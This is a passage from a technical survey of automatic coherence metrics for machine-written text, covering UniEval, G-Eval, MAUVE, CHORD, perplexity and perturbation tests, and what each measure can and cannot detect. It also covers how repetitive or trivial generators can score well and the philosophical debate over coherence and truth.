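Zhong and colleagues wanted separate scores for coherence, fluency and other qualities from a single model. Their evaluator, UniEval, gets them by answering yes-or-no questions. For the coherence of a summary, the model receives the summary, the article and the question "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" The score uses the probabilities of the two possible answers:

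> score = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" a probability of 0.1, with the remaining 0.6 spread over words that don't answer the question. The score is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75. Dividing by the sum removes the effect of the other words and keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the benefit of separate scores with a machine-written summary about the footballer Harry Kane. In one sentence he is nominated for two awards, in the next he is "released from the awards ceremony", and in the last he appears in a new animation. Each sentence is grammatical, but together they don't form a coherent whole. On a scale from 0 to 1, human experts gave the summary 0 for coherence and 1 for fluency, and UniEval gave it 0.04 and 0.92.

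UniEval uses a question format, but it is a classifier trained on damaged text. It is built on T5, a language model from Google. Zhong and colleagues first trained it on about 185,000 yes-or-no questions from other tasks, including whether one statement follows from another and whether a sentence is the opening of a news story. They then trained it on 30,000 examples for each quality, half of them damaged. The damaged coherence examples had a sentence swapped in, as described above, and the damaged fluency examples had a stretch of words repeated, deleted or scrambled.

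In this training, only the early questions about whether one statement follows from another are relevant to the bridge pair. But the later coherence examples all contrast an intact summary with one containing a sentence from elsewhere, so it isn't clear how much of what the model learns about logic carries over to the coherence score.

UniEval scores single texts. The published version uses the source article to rate a summary's coherence, and needs a human-written reference only for some other qualities. The model can also answer questions it was not trained on, and Liu, Zhu and colleagues used this to leave out the article and ask whether a passage was "coherent and logically consistent".

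### LLM judges and G-Eval

Recent language models follow instructions well enough that a researcher can skip the special training and ask for a rating. Liu, Zhu and colleagues give an example prompt that tells the model to act as a strict rater and mark a document from 0 (incoherent or self-contradictory) to 10 (flawless), judging the writing and not the topic or opinions. The model must give the number before a one-sentence reason, so that the reason can't influence the rating.

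G-Eval, an influential method for getting finer-grained ratings, comes from Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*. To rate the coherence of a summary it proceeds as follows:

1. The researcher writes a description of the task and a definition of coherence. The definition asks for a well-structured summary that builds "from sentence to sentence to a coherent body of information about a topic".
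2. The language model writes its own list of evaluation steps from that description. The researcher can keep the list and reuse it for every text.
3. The model receives the description, the steps, the article and the summary, followed by a form with a blank for the coherence rating, from 1 to 5.
4. A program reads off the probability of each possible rating and takes the weighted average.

The last step addresses two problems that Liu, Iter and colleagues noticed when they asked for plain ratings. On some tasks the model gave nearly everything the same mark, such as a 3. It also tended to answer in whole numbers even when the prompt requested decimals, which led to many ties. The weighted average is:

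> score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

Here are two invented texts for which the most probable rating is 3:

| Rating | Probability for text A | Probability for text B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 |

Text A scores 0.2 + 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 3.4, and text B scores 0.6 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.9. With plain ratings, they would have tied. The average also discards information, because a model that gives ratings of 1 and 5 a probability of 0.5 each produces the same score as a model that gives a rating of 3 a probability of 1.

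The model may also put some probability on tokens that aren't ratings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore divides each rating's probability by the total for the five ratings. If the probabilities of the ratings for text A added up to only 0.8, in the same proportions as before, the plain formula would give 2.72, and the division would bring the score back to 3.4.

Some models don't provide their probabilities. GPT-4 didn't when Liu, Iter and colleagues used it in 2023, so they sampled each rating 20 times and used the share of each answer as its probability. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) still used 20 samples. Sampling adds noise. For text A, the standard error of an average of 20 ratings is about 0.18, which is large compared with the small differences between texts that the method is meant to detect.

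Researchers use the same averaging on other scales. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of models that behave harmfully after fine-tuning, GPT-4o rates each answer's coherence from 0 to 100. If it gives "30" a probability of 60% and "40" a probability of 40%, the score is the weighted average, 34. The study uses these scores to filter out nonsensical or off-topic answers that might otherwise be counted as harmful.

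An LLM judge can score a single text and doesn't need a collection of human-written texts. It needs a source document only if the prompt calls for one. G-Eval's prompt for scoring summaries includes the source article, but Liu, Zhu and colleagues removed the article when they adapted the method to standalone passages.

The method relies on the model applying the stated definition of coherence, and doing so roughly as readers would. The published example gives some reason to doubt that it applies the definition. One of the evaluation steps the model generated was to check whether the summary covers the article's main topic and key points. This tests coverage, and a coherent summary could fail it. Liu, Iter and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model used as a judge favours text written by language models, because the judge and the writer may use similar criteria for good text.

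For the bridge pair, LLM judges have one clear advantage over the other methods here, because a researcher can ask them directly whether the conclusion follows. The standard coherence prompts don't include that question. G-Eval defines coherence in terms of structure and organization. The 0-to-10 prompt does include logical consistency, but the invalid bridge argument is consistent, so a judge could follow the instructions and still give it full marks.

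### MAUVE

Distributional metrics, unlike all of these, measure whether a generator's output as a whole resembles human writing. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) designed the best known, MAUVE, to penalize a generator both for writing text that people would hardly ever write, such as endless repetition, and for lacking the variety of human writing. Generative perplexity can detect at most the first of these failures.

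MAUVE compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human texts, often several thousand of each. A language model, by default GPT-2 Large, turns each text into a vector, which is the model's hidden state at the last token. The k-means algorithm then sorts the vectors from both collections together into clusters of similar texts, commonly one cluster for every ten texts. Counting how many texts from each collection fall into each cluster gives two histograms, P for the human texts and Q for the generated ones.

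The remaining task is to compare the histograms. The standard tool is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one histogram serves as a prediction of another:

> KL(P | R) = P(1) log[P(1)/R(1)] + P(2) log[P(2)/R(2)] + …

It is 0 if the two are identical, but it becomes infinite if R has an empty cluster where P doesn't. To avoid this, MAUVE compares each histogram with a mixture of both, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, where λ lies between 0 and 1. Each value of λ gives one point on a curve:

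> ( exp[−c × KL(Q | R)], exp[−c × KL(P | R)] )

The constant c, usually 5, sets the scale. As λ moves from 0 to 1, the points trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. The area is 1 if the histograms match exactly and falls towards 0 as they diverge.

Suppose there are only two clusters, news stories and recipes. Half the human texts are in each, and the generator writes only news stories. At λ = 1/2 the mixture is three quarters news and one quarter recipes, which gives the point (0.24, 0.49). The area under the whole curve is about 0.28. The generator loses most of the available score because it never writes a recipe, even if its news stories are good.

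That example also shows that MAUVE is only loosely tied to coherence. No step in the procedure measures coherence, so it can affect the score only if the vectors separate coherent and incoherent texts into different clusters.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how stable MAUVE scores are. Pillutla and colleagues reported that MAUVE could be highly robust to the choice of vectors and clustering method. Kornhardt and colleagues found that for one diffusion model the score depended on the number of samples and clusters, and had not settled even at 5,000 samples with the usual one cluster per ten texts. MAUVE scores from two papers are hard to compare if the settings differ. Kornhardt and colleagues' own metric, SOL, avoids clustering and represents each text by its hidden states at every token instead of only the last.

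### CHORD

Liu, Zhu and colleagues introduced CHORD in September 2026 to bring coherence into this kind of comparison, mainly by changing the vectors. CHORD inserts each text into a fixed prompt that starts "This paragraph:", quotes the text and continues "considering its coherence and ordering of its ideas, means in one word:". A language model processes the prompt, and CHORD uses the hidden state at the last token, where the model is about to produce its one-word answer, as the text's vector. The model is frozen, meaning it gets no further training for this task. The default is Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, and the vector has 5,120 entries, taken from the third-to-last layer.

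CHORD uses the model's hidden state rather than the word the model would generate. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues looked at what the model would have generated, damaged texts did make "incoherent" more likely, but many outputs were useless continuations such as "what is it called when". The hidden state separated good collections from damaged ones more clearly.

To compare the two collections of vectors, CHORD uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Imagine measuring the similarity of any two texts as a number between 0 and 1. If a generator wrote exactly as people do, a generated text would be about as similar to a human text, on average, as two human texts are to each other or two generated texts are to each other. If it writes differently, similarity across the two groups falls below similarity within them. MMD measures this shortfall:

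> MMD² = (average similarity within the generated texts) + (average similarity within the human texts) − 2 × (average similarity between generated and human texts)

With averages of 0.70 within the generated texts, 0.65 within the human texts and 0.60 between the groups, the result is 0.70 + 0.65 − 1.20 = 0.15. For two texts with hidden states a and b, the similarity is:

> k(a, b) = exp( −|a − b|² / 2σ² )

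Identical vectors have a similarity of 1, and similarity falls towards 0 as the distance |a − b| grows, at a rate set by the constant σ. Liu, Zhu and colleagues set σ to the median distance between texts in a separate set of human writing, so two human texts at that distance have a similarity of about 0.61. They then keep σ fixed so that all comparisons use the same scale.

The averages within each group include every text's similarity to itself, which is always 1, so the score is slightly above 0 even for two samples of human writing. On web text, a fresh human sample scored 0.0017, GPT-2 Large scored 0.198 and MDLM, a diffusion model, scored 0.580. These scores are meaningful only relative to one another. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues replaced the encoder with a smaller model trained to imitate it, GPT-2 Large's score halved to about 0.100 and MDLM's rose to 0.751, but the order of the generators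 stayed the same.

CHORD assumes that the prompt makes differences in coherence prominent in the hidden state. Liu, Zhu and colleagues call the metric coherence-aware rather than coherence-only because the vectors can also retain other properties of the text. A set of perfectly coherent recipes could therefore score badly against a reference set of news texts. The researchers advise keeping the model, the prompt, and the subject area and format of the reference texts fixed.

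Neither MAUVE nor CHORD is designed to score a single text. With only one text, MAUVE's histogram would have a single bar. CHORD's formula would still produce a number, but it would reflect only how far that text is from human texts in general. A developer could use either metric to compare two versions of a model, but not to decide whether to trust a particular reasoning trace.

| Method | Main assumption | Scores a single text? | Needs a source text? | Needs a human collection when scoring? |
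|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Real incoherence resembles the training damage | Yes | No | No |
| Generative perplexity | Coherent text is predictable to the scorer | Yes | No | No |
| BARTScore, for coherence | Good text is easy to generate from its source | Yes | Yes | No |
| UniEval, for summary coherence | Real incoherence resembles a swapped-in sentence | Yes | Yes | No |
| LLM judge, including G-Eval | The model applies the definition much as readers would | Yes | Depends on the prompt | No |
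| MAUVE | Good output falls into the same clusters as human text, in the same proportions | No | No | Yes |
| CHORD | The prompted hidden state reflects coherence | No | No | Yes |

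## Mathematical results on which texts score best

Anyone who knows a metric's formula can use it to look for the text that would score best. Aiming for a high score does no harm if that text is good writing, but for several of the metrics described so far, it is text that nobody would want to read.

### Repetition and adjacent similarity

The easiest case is the average cosine between neighbouring sentences, which reaches its maximum of 1 when a text repeats a single sentence. For example, repeating "The bridge is closed" ten times gives nine neighbouring pairs, each with a cosine of 1. The average is 1 only if every pair has a cosine of 1. If sentences are represented by word counts, this means that every sentence uses the same words in the same proportions, so adding a new word to any one sentence lowers the average below 1.

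Gibberish can also get the highest score on a simple count. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, point out that a nonsensical text consisting only of connectives gets the highest possible connective ratio, 1.0. However, a good paragraph may also reach the maximum for noun overlap, which only requires each pair of neighbouring sentences to share a noun.

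### Why perplexity favours a generator that repeats itself

Developers mostly report generative perplexity as an average over many texts from one generator, so the question is which generator scores best. Franca and Tong answer it by splitting the score into two parts, a step they credit to Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026).

Let G(x) be the probability that the generator writes the text x, R(x) the probability that the scorer assigns to x, and L the number of tokens in each text. The logarithm of generative perplexity is the average of −log R(x) over the generator's texts, divided by L. For any one text,

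> −log R(x) = −log G(x) + log[G(x) / R(x)]

because the two log G(x) terms cancel. Averaging both sides over the texts that the generator writes gives

> log(generative perplexity) = [H(G) + KL(G | R)] / L

H(G) is the generator's entropy, the average of −log G(x). It measures how varied the output is, and it equals 0 if the generator writes the same text every time. KL(G | R) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in MAUVE, and is 0 if the generator matches the scorer exactly.

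Ordinary perplexity splits in the same way, but its first term is the entropy of the human texts in the test set. That term is the same for every model tested, so a model can score lower only by fitting human writing more closely. In generative perplexity, the first term is the entropy of the generator's own texts, which the generator can lower by producing less varied texts.

A generator gets the best possible perplexity by emitting only the text to which the scorer R assigns the highest probability. That text has the lowest value of −log R(x), and an average of these values can't be lower than the lowest one.

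Suppose only two texts exist, A and B, each one token long, and the scorer gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4.

| Generator | Entropy | Divergence from scorer | Sum | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes A 60% of the time, like the scorer | 0.673 | 0 | 0.673 | 1.96 |
| Writes A 80% of the time | 0.500 | 0.092 | 0.592 | 1.81 |
| Always writes A | 0 | 0.511 | 0.511 | 1.67 |

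The generator that copies the scorer exactly scores worst of the three, and scores improve as generators get closer to always writing A. Even if the scorer were a perfect model of human writing, a generator that wrote exactly as people do would score worse than one that always wrote the same text.

This result concerns variety and doesn't show that perplexity favours incoherent text. The scorer's most probable text might be coherent, but nobody can search all possible texts of 1,024 tokens to find out.

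### Four generators that need no training

Franca and Tong studied incoherence directly by writing four simple programs designed to produce nonsense. The programs use only counts of common tokens and phrases, without any learning or queries to the scorer. The table compares their output with real text and the output of two trained diffusion models on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. "Unigram entropy" is the token entropy that researchers report as a check on repetition.

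| Source | How it produces text | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | Written by people | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| Periodic-400 | Cycles through the 400 commonest tokens, in order of frequency | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Mirror-5000 | Draws half a text at random from the 5,000 commonest tokens, then repeats that half | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank-5000 | Joins random five-token phrases from the 5,000 commonest | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 |
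| Top-64 | Draws each token at random from the 64 commonest | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 |
| Plaid | Trained diffusion model | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| MDLM | Trained diffusion model | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 |

Periodic-400 opens with a comma, "the", a full stop and "to of and a in", and continues in the same way. Yet it has better perplexity than 11 of the 12 trained generators in the comparison, probably because a 1,024-token text goes through its 400-token list about two and a half times. From the second pass onwards, the scorer can predict each token from the first pass.

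List lengths other than 400 tokens also gave perplexities far better than real text, between 4.73 and 7.14, with entropies between 5.18 and 5.64, within the range of the trained models. On LM1B, a news corpus with shorter texts, a cycle of 64 tokens scored 29.4, against 56.9 for real text and 72.1 for the best trained model.

Phrase bank-5000 and Top-64 are weaker evidence because both have lower entropy than any trained model on OpenWebText, which would make a careful reader of the two columns suspicious. Periodic-400 and Mirror-5000 pass both checks. MAUVE detects all four programs, and three of the study's four LLM judges ranked them below every trained model.

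### Why the entropy check fails

Periodic-400 cycles through 400 tokens, so each appears almost equally often within a text, and the unigram entropy is close to log 400 (5.99), the maximum for 400 tokens. This is the highest entropy reported in the table, even though Periodic-400 generates the same text every time and its true entropy H(G) is therefore 0. The calculation doesn't detect this repetition because it doesn't compare texts with one another.

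Estimating H(G) and subtracting it would work in the toy case, leaving a divergence of 0 for the generator that copies the scorer and 0.511 for the one that always writes A. With real texts, H(G) cannot be estimated reliably. A test set of 1,024 generated texts will usually contain no duplicates, and the simplest estimate is then log 1,024 whether the generator can write a million different texts or many billions.

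Even a perfect estimate of the divergence KL(G | R) would be a lenient measure. If a generator imitates the scorer exactly, except that it never writes a set of texts that together have half of the scorer's probability, its divergence is log 2, or 0.69, for the whole text. Over 1,024 tokens, that is less than 0.001 per token, which is too small to notice.

Franca and Tong also tried position-wise entropy, which measures how much the token at each position varies from text to text and averages the results across positions. Periodic-400 scores 0, so the measure detects it. The measure doesn't detect Mirror-5000, because each position on its own looks random even though the second half of the text copies the first. When they adjusted perplexity for position-wise entropy, Mirror-5000 scored better than every trained diffusion model in the comparison.

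The underlying problem extends well beyond perplexity. Let s(x) be any score for a single text, whether a cosine, a classifier's output or a judge's rating. A generator's average score is

> G(x₁)s(x₁) + G(x₂)s(x₂) + … ≤ the highest value of s(x)

A generator can reach the highest possible average score by always producing the same top-scoring text. If a judge gives a story 5 out of 5, a program that prints only that story averages 5. Human raters who see one text at a time also miss this repetition.

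This is a serious problem for a developer comparing generators. Some trained diffusion models do become more repetitive as they take more sampling steps, while their perplexity improves. It hardly matters to someone deciding whether to trust one reasoning trace, because they aren't assessing variety.

### Errors that an average hides

Perplexity also averages over the tokens within a text, and that does affect a single trace. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a theorem about it for the task of copying a string of 0s and 1s. They make these assumptions:

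- The model is a decoder-only Transformer, the design behind most current language models. It represents the positions of tokens in a "compact" way, a technical condition that most methods in common use satisfy.
- The model always outputs the bit it finds more probable.
- There is an infinite string of which the model copies every opening stretch correctly, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than 1/2.

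For every ε > 0, at every sufficiently large length there is a string that the model copies wrongly, even though the log-perplexity of the correct copy is below −log(1 − γ) + ε. If the model is completely certain of the original string (γ = 0), the log-perplexity of the correct copy in these failures approaches 0, the best possible value, as the strings get longer.

The proof takes a long string that the model copies correctly and flips one bit. A result by Pasten and colleagues (2025) implies that two long inputs of equal length produce almost the same output probabilities if they end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough share of their bits. Given the altered string, the model therefore still writes out the original, so its copy is wrong at the flipped bit. The model gives that bit a low probability, which raises the perplexity, but perplexity averages log probabilities over the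 whole string, so the effect of one bit shrinks as the string gets longer. If the model gives the flipped bit a probability of one in a million and the correct bit at every other position 0.999, the perplexity is about 4.0 for a string of 10 bits and 1.002 for a string of 10,000.

Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, using a string of zeros and the same string with a 1 at the end. As the strings got longer, the model's chance of copying the final 1 fell sharply and the perplexities of the two strings converged, though the results were noisy because the model sometimes tried to stop early. The guarantee is weaker when the model samples each bit randomly instead of always choosing the more probable one, and it then depends on how the model's confidence compares with the string's length.

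The theorem concerns a model's perplexity on its own task, and it shows only that such failures exist, not that they are common. But the last step of its proof applies more widely, because dividing by length shrinks the effect of any local error, whichever model does the scoring. If a false step in a 5,000-token reasoning trace adds 10 to the sum of the −log p terms, which is a lot for one token, the perplexity rises by only 0.2%. A false step also need not be surprising to the scoring model, as the bridge pair shows.

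Cedro and Martens give a more readable example from research on explaining the decisions of AI systems, such as why a program rated a loan applicant a good risk. They wrote an explanation with no content, including the sentence "Therefore, the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction." They then compared it with a real explanation, using Llama-3.1-8B to compute perplexity:

| Measure | Real explanation | Empty explanation |
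|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 15.10 | 17.37 |
| Distinct word pairs, as a share of all pairs | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Distinct words, as a share of all words | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Verbs, as a share of all words | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Connectives, as a share of all words | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The two texts have similar perplexity, and the empty one scores better on three of the other four measures. This comparison covers only one pair of texts, and the empty one was written to make a point. Its sentences are linked, consistent and on topic, so it is not clearly incoherent. It lacks information, which none of these measures was designed to detect.

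Cedro and Martens propose seven new metrics as a remedy. One of them, the Fluency-Diversity Rate, squares the share of distinct word pairs and divides the result by the logarithm of perplexity. Putting the published figures into that formula gives 0.31 for both the real explanation and the empty one.

### What a representation leaves out

Distributional metrics have a much better optimum because human writing can reach it. If the generated collection is identical to the human one, MAUVE is 1 and CHORD's MMD is 0. However, other collections can also get a perfect score.

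If two texts have the same representation, such as the same vector, no later step can tell them apart. The general theorem is the data-processing inequality. For a broad family of divergences D, with P for human texts, G for generated texts and T for the conversion,

> D(T(P) | T(G)) ≤ D(P | G)

The difference between the representations can be smaller than the difference between the texts, but never larger.

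Suppose the human collection consists of valid arguments like the first bridge example, and a generator writes only an invalid version of each one, using the same words. If each text is represented by the average of its word vectors, as in LSA, the two sets of vectors are identical, so any distance between them is 0.

Modern encoders rarely give two different texts the same vector, but the vectors may differ only slightly. MAUVE then loses more information when it clusters the vectors, because it treats all texts in a cluster as the same.

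Franca and Tong tried four distances with each of five encoders and found that the choice of encoder affected the ranking of generators much more than the choice of distance. With the encoder fixed, the rankings were almost identical across distances, with an average rank correlation of 0.97. Changing the encoder could move one model, ELF-M, from second place to ninth. They therefore recommend combining metrics that use very different representations.

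Avoiding a neural encoder doesn't remove the limit. Franca and Tong's own metric, Jeffreys coding divergence, compares two collections of text by measuring how well a compression program fitted to one compresses the other. It works on raw text, but the program predicts each bit from at most the previous two and a half bytes, roughly two or three letters. Franca and Tong acknowledge that the metric can't detect long-range coherence.

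### Coherence and truth

These results all concern flaws in particular scores, but even a perfect measure of coherence might not be a guide to truth. Philosophers have studied this question because some of them, called coherentists, hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. An old objection is that the events in a good novel also fit together, even though the story is made up.

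The mathematical debate grew out of an example by the philosopher C.I. Lewis, described in Erik Olsson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. Several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. Each report alone is weak evidence, but their agreement makes the story probable, because false witnesses would be unlikely to choose the same falsehood. Here "coherence" means how well claims support or agree with one another in terms of probability, not how smoothly a text reads.

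Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, asked whether more coherence always means more reason to believe, other things being equal. Their model has one witness per claim. All witnesses are equally reliable, though not perfectly so. They are independent in a strict sense: whether a witness reports a claim depends only on whether that claim is true, and not on the other facts or the other reports. Bovens and Hartmann then show that four plausible principles can't all hold:

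- Separability: the more coherent a set of claims, the more confident we should be that all of them are true, other things being equal.
- Holism: coherence is a property of sets of claims of any size.
- Ordering: of any two sets, one is at least as coherent as the other.
- Probabilism: coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims and their combinations.

The proof is a counterexample that works for every possible measure at once. Let aᵢ be the probability, before any reports, that exactly i of the claims are false. Let x be the chance that a witness reports a claim if it is false, divided by the chance if it is true, so that reliability is 1 − x. For three claims, the probability that all are true, once the witnesses have reported them, is

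> a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets of three claims with the same starting probability, 0.05, of being entirely true:

| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Probability all true, reliability 0.9 | Probability all true, reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Second set | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

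The second set is more probable when the witnesses are reliable, and the first is more probable when they are poor. A measure that depends only on the probabilities of the claims must rank the two sets the same way in both cases, so if it ranks either set as more coherent, that set will be the less probable one in one of the two cases. A tie also fails, because equally coherent sets should be equally believable.

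This result rules out a universal guide, but a coherence measure can still be useful. The differences in the example are small, and with pairs of claims the problem disappears once the starting probability is held fixed. Bovens and Hartmann regard Ordering as the weakest of the four principles, and giving it up would mean that some sets of claims can't be ranked. In *Why There Cannot Be a Single Probabilistic Measure of Coherence* (2005), they argue that measuring coherence takes several numbers instead of one.

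Other philosophers dispute what "other things being equal" should cover. Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, shows that other plausible conditions avoid the contradiction. Meijs and Douven (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, suggest ways around both this result and a separate impossibility result by Olsson. These replies may rescue a theory of justification, but they are less useful for scoring machine-written text, because the scorer seldom knows how reliable the source is and so can't hold its reliability fixed.

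The coherence measures that philosophers have proposed also give high scores to repetition. One divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is, so any claim repeated word for word gets the top score of 1. Another, by Tomoji Shogenji, divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. A claim with a probability of 0.1 scores 10 if two witnesses make it, 100 if three do and 1,000 if four do.

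### When one author writes every sentence

Such a rise makes sense when the witnesses are independent. Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.1, and each witness is twice as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. One witness raises the probability to 0.18. Ten independent witnesses double the odds ten times, which raises the probability to 0.99.

This result depends on two conditions, the first of which is that each witness has some credibility. Olsson proved in 2002 that independent reports that are worthless individually remain worthless together, however well they agree. In the example, a worthless witness multiplies the odds by 1, so ten of them leave the probability at 0.1. The philosopher Michael Huemer, who had published an early version of this argument, later rejected it, arguing that its formal conditions misstate what independence and lack of credibility mean. The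 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the original conditions are still standard.

The other condition is independence, which a text by one author doesn't meet. Bovens and Hartmann note that sources acting in unison are indistinguishable from a single source. If an author asserts the claim once and then writes nine more sentences to agree with it, regardless of the facts, the probability stays at 0.18. A language model generates each sentence based on the earlier ones, which is part of why its sentences agree. Asking the same model for ten separate answers helps less than it seems to, because all ten share whatever mistakes the model learned in training.

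Coherence in a single author's text can still be evidence of truth, but for a different reason. It is evidence to the extent that the author would have found it harder to write coherently if they were wrong. A student who makes an arithmetic slip may reach a contradiction three lines later, so a consistent solution is some evidence that there was no slip. Training a model to write coherently whether or not it is right weakens that evidence.

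A contradiction shows that a text contains a false statement, regardless of who wrote it or why. If one sentence of a trace says that the bridge is cracked and another denies it, at least one is false.

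## Experiments that damage a text on purpose

A perturbation test needs no human ratings, because the experimenter did the damage and knows which version should be worse.

The results are hard to interpret because an editor who makes one sentence contradict another also changes its wording, length and perhaps style, and any of these can move a score. The experiment therefore needs a control, such as a harmless paraphrase of the same sentence. If the contradiction and the paraphrase each lower the score by five points, the metric is responding to the editing rather than to incoherence.

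### Shuffled sentences

The most common perturbation, shuffling, avoids much of this problem because the damaged copy contains the same sentences as the original. In the standard version of the test, which Barzilay and Lapata used for the entity grid, a program is right if it scores the original above the shuffled copy, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from Facebook, on original and shuffled Wall Street Journal articles for about ten minutes. The model then distinguished the two with 97.8% accuracy, up from the previous record of about 93%. They took this success as a reason to distrust the test. A model trained on shuffled text can pass by learning the signs of shuffling, for example that real articles seldom open with "However, he".

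They therefore proposed banning such training. An ordinary language model computes the probability of the original and shuffled versions, and the less probable one counts as shuffled. GPT-2 Medium got 91.2% of the Wall Street Journal articles right this way. GPT-2 Large got only 73.2% and the smallest GPT-2 47.2%, although all three scored above 90% on legal texts. A good result with one scoring model is therefore weak evidence of how well another will do.

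Laban and colleagues also made the test harder by shuffling blocks of several sentences while keeping the order within each block. When a 20-sentence text is shuffled in blocks of five, at most three of its 19 pairs of neighbouring sentences were not neighbours in the original. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Sentences per block | Human readers, Wall Street Journal | GPT-2 Medium, Wall Street Journal | GPT-2 Medium, Reddit stories |
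|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5 | 95.3 | 89.5 |
| 3 | 93.0 | 89.5 | 66.1 |
| 5 | 94.0 | 85.3 | 53.8 |

On Reddit stories the model's accuracy ends up close to chance. Nobody measured how well people do on those stories, so the fair comparison between the model and readers is on the newspaper articles, where the model trails by about nine points at the largest block size. The readers also needed about 40% more time for the larger blocks. Shuffling single sentences mainly tests local coherence, and success on that test doesn't fully carry over to judging the order of whole passages.

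### Misplaced sentences and minimal pairs

In a sentence intrusion test, the inserted sentence comes from an unrelated document, so a program can often find it by its vocabulary alone. In a related test, the program has to work out where a removed sentence belongs. Laban and colleagues note that programs often place only 10–20% of these sentences correctly, but that some sentences may fit in more than one place.

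None of these tests isolates what makes the damaged text incoherent. In *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021) instead used minimal pairs, two texts that differ in one respect. They measured surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to a word. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. They counted the model as correct on a pair if the incoherent version had the higher average surprisal.

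The last row below comes from DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 with further training on Reddit conversations, and the others from the smallest GPT-2.

| Change | Share of pairs the model gets right |
|---|---|
| Shuffle all the sentences of a short story | 0.86 |
| Shuffle only the sentences before the ending, and measure the ending | 0.50 |
| Replace the ending of a story with an implausible one | 0.61 |
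| Replace "since" with "although" where "since" refers to time | 0.96 |
| Replace "as" with "although" where "as" means "because" | 0.44 |
| Replace a pronoun such as "him" with "the man at the top of the ladder" | 0.42–0.56, depending on genre |
| Have one speaker, not two, claim to be a nurse and a kindergarten teacher | 0.59 |

The model handled the temporal "since" almost perfectly, but did no better than chance when "although" replaced a causal "as", which turns a reason into a concession. Its perplexity was also not clearly lower for a pronoun than for a clumsy repetition, so evaluators can't rely on perplexity to catch a writer who repeats nouns to raise an overlap score.

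Some of the errors are caused by flaws in the test. Beyer and colleagues read the stories with shuffled beginnings and found that the ending sometimes still followed naturally. Some of the statements treated as contradictory were also compatible. For example, a kindergarten teacher may well want to be a famous artist.

Surprisal also has a weakness that isn't limited to old models like GPT-2. *When Context Misleads* (2026) studies "coherence illusions" in Dutch, where an irrelevant part of the context happens to match a word that makes the text incoherent. An invented English example is "Anna has never played tennis, but her brother plays every week. Today Anna played tennis again." The word "again" makes no sense, but it seems to fit because her brother plays. In incoherent texts, the word that caused the problem had lower surprisal when the irrelevant context matched it than when it didn't.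 Studies of human readers show a similar effect.

### Success on shuffled articles and failure on real output

Researchers hope that a metric that passes these tests will also work on real output. *Rethinking Coherence Modeling* (Mohiuddin, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2021) checked this with five coherence models, all trained on shuffled Wall Street Journal articles. Each model had to score a human translation of a news story above a machine translation of it, in 20,680 pairs from a yearly translation competition. Three participants who ranked 100 samples generally agreed that the human version was more coherent.

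| Model | Shuffle test (% right) | Translations (% right) | Translations after retraining (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity grid | 81.6 | 51.8 | 48.7 |
| Neural entity grid | 84.4 | 54.8 | 52.6 |
| Neural entity grid with word vectors | 88.5 | 49.3 | 56.8 |
| Transferable model, which compares adjoining sentences | 91.8 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| Unified model, which combines grammar, relations and topic | 93.2 | 43.4 | 77.4 |

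The ranking almost reverses between detecting shuffled articles and judging translations. The unified model is the best at the first task and the worst at the second, where it does worse than chance. Mohiuddin and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because translation systems mostly work sentence by sentence. Both versions therefore have their sentences in the same order, and a model that has learned to detect bad order finds none in either.

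For the last column, they retrained the models on translations from earlier years. The unified model improved by 34 points, two others improved by less than ten, and the two simplest got slightly worse. The improvements may have little to do with coherence, because a model trained to tell human translations from machine ones can use any regular feature of machine translation, such as odd word choices.

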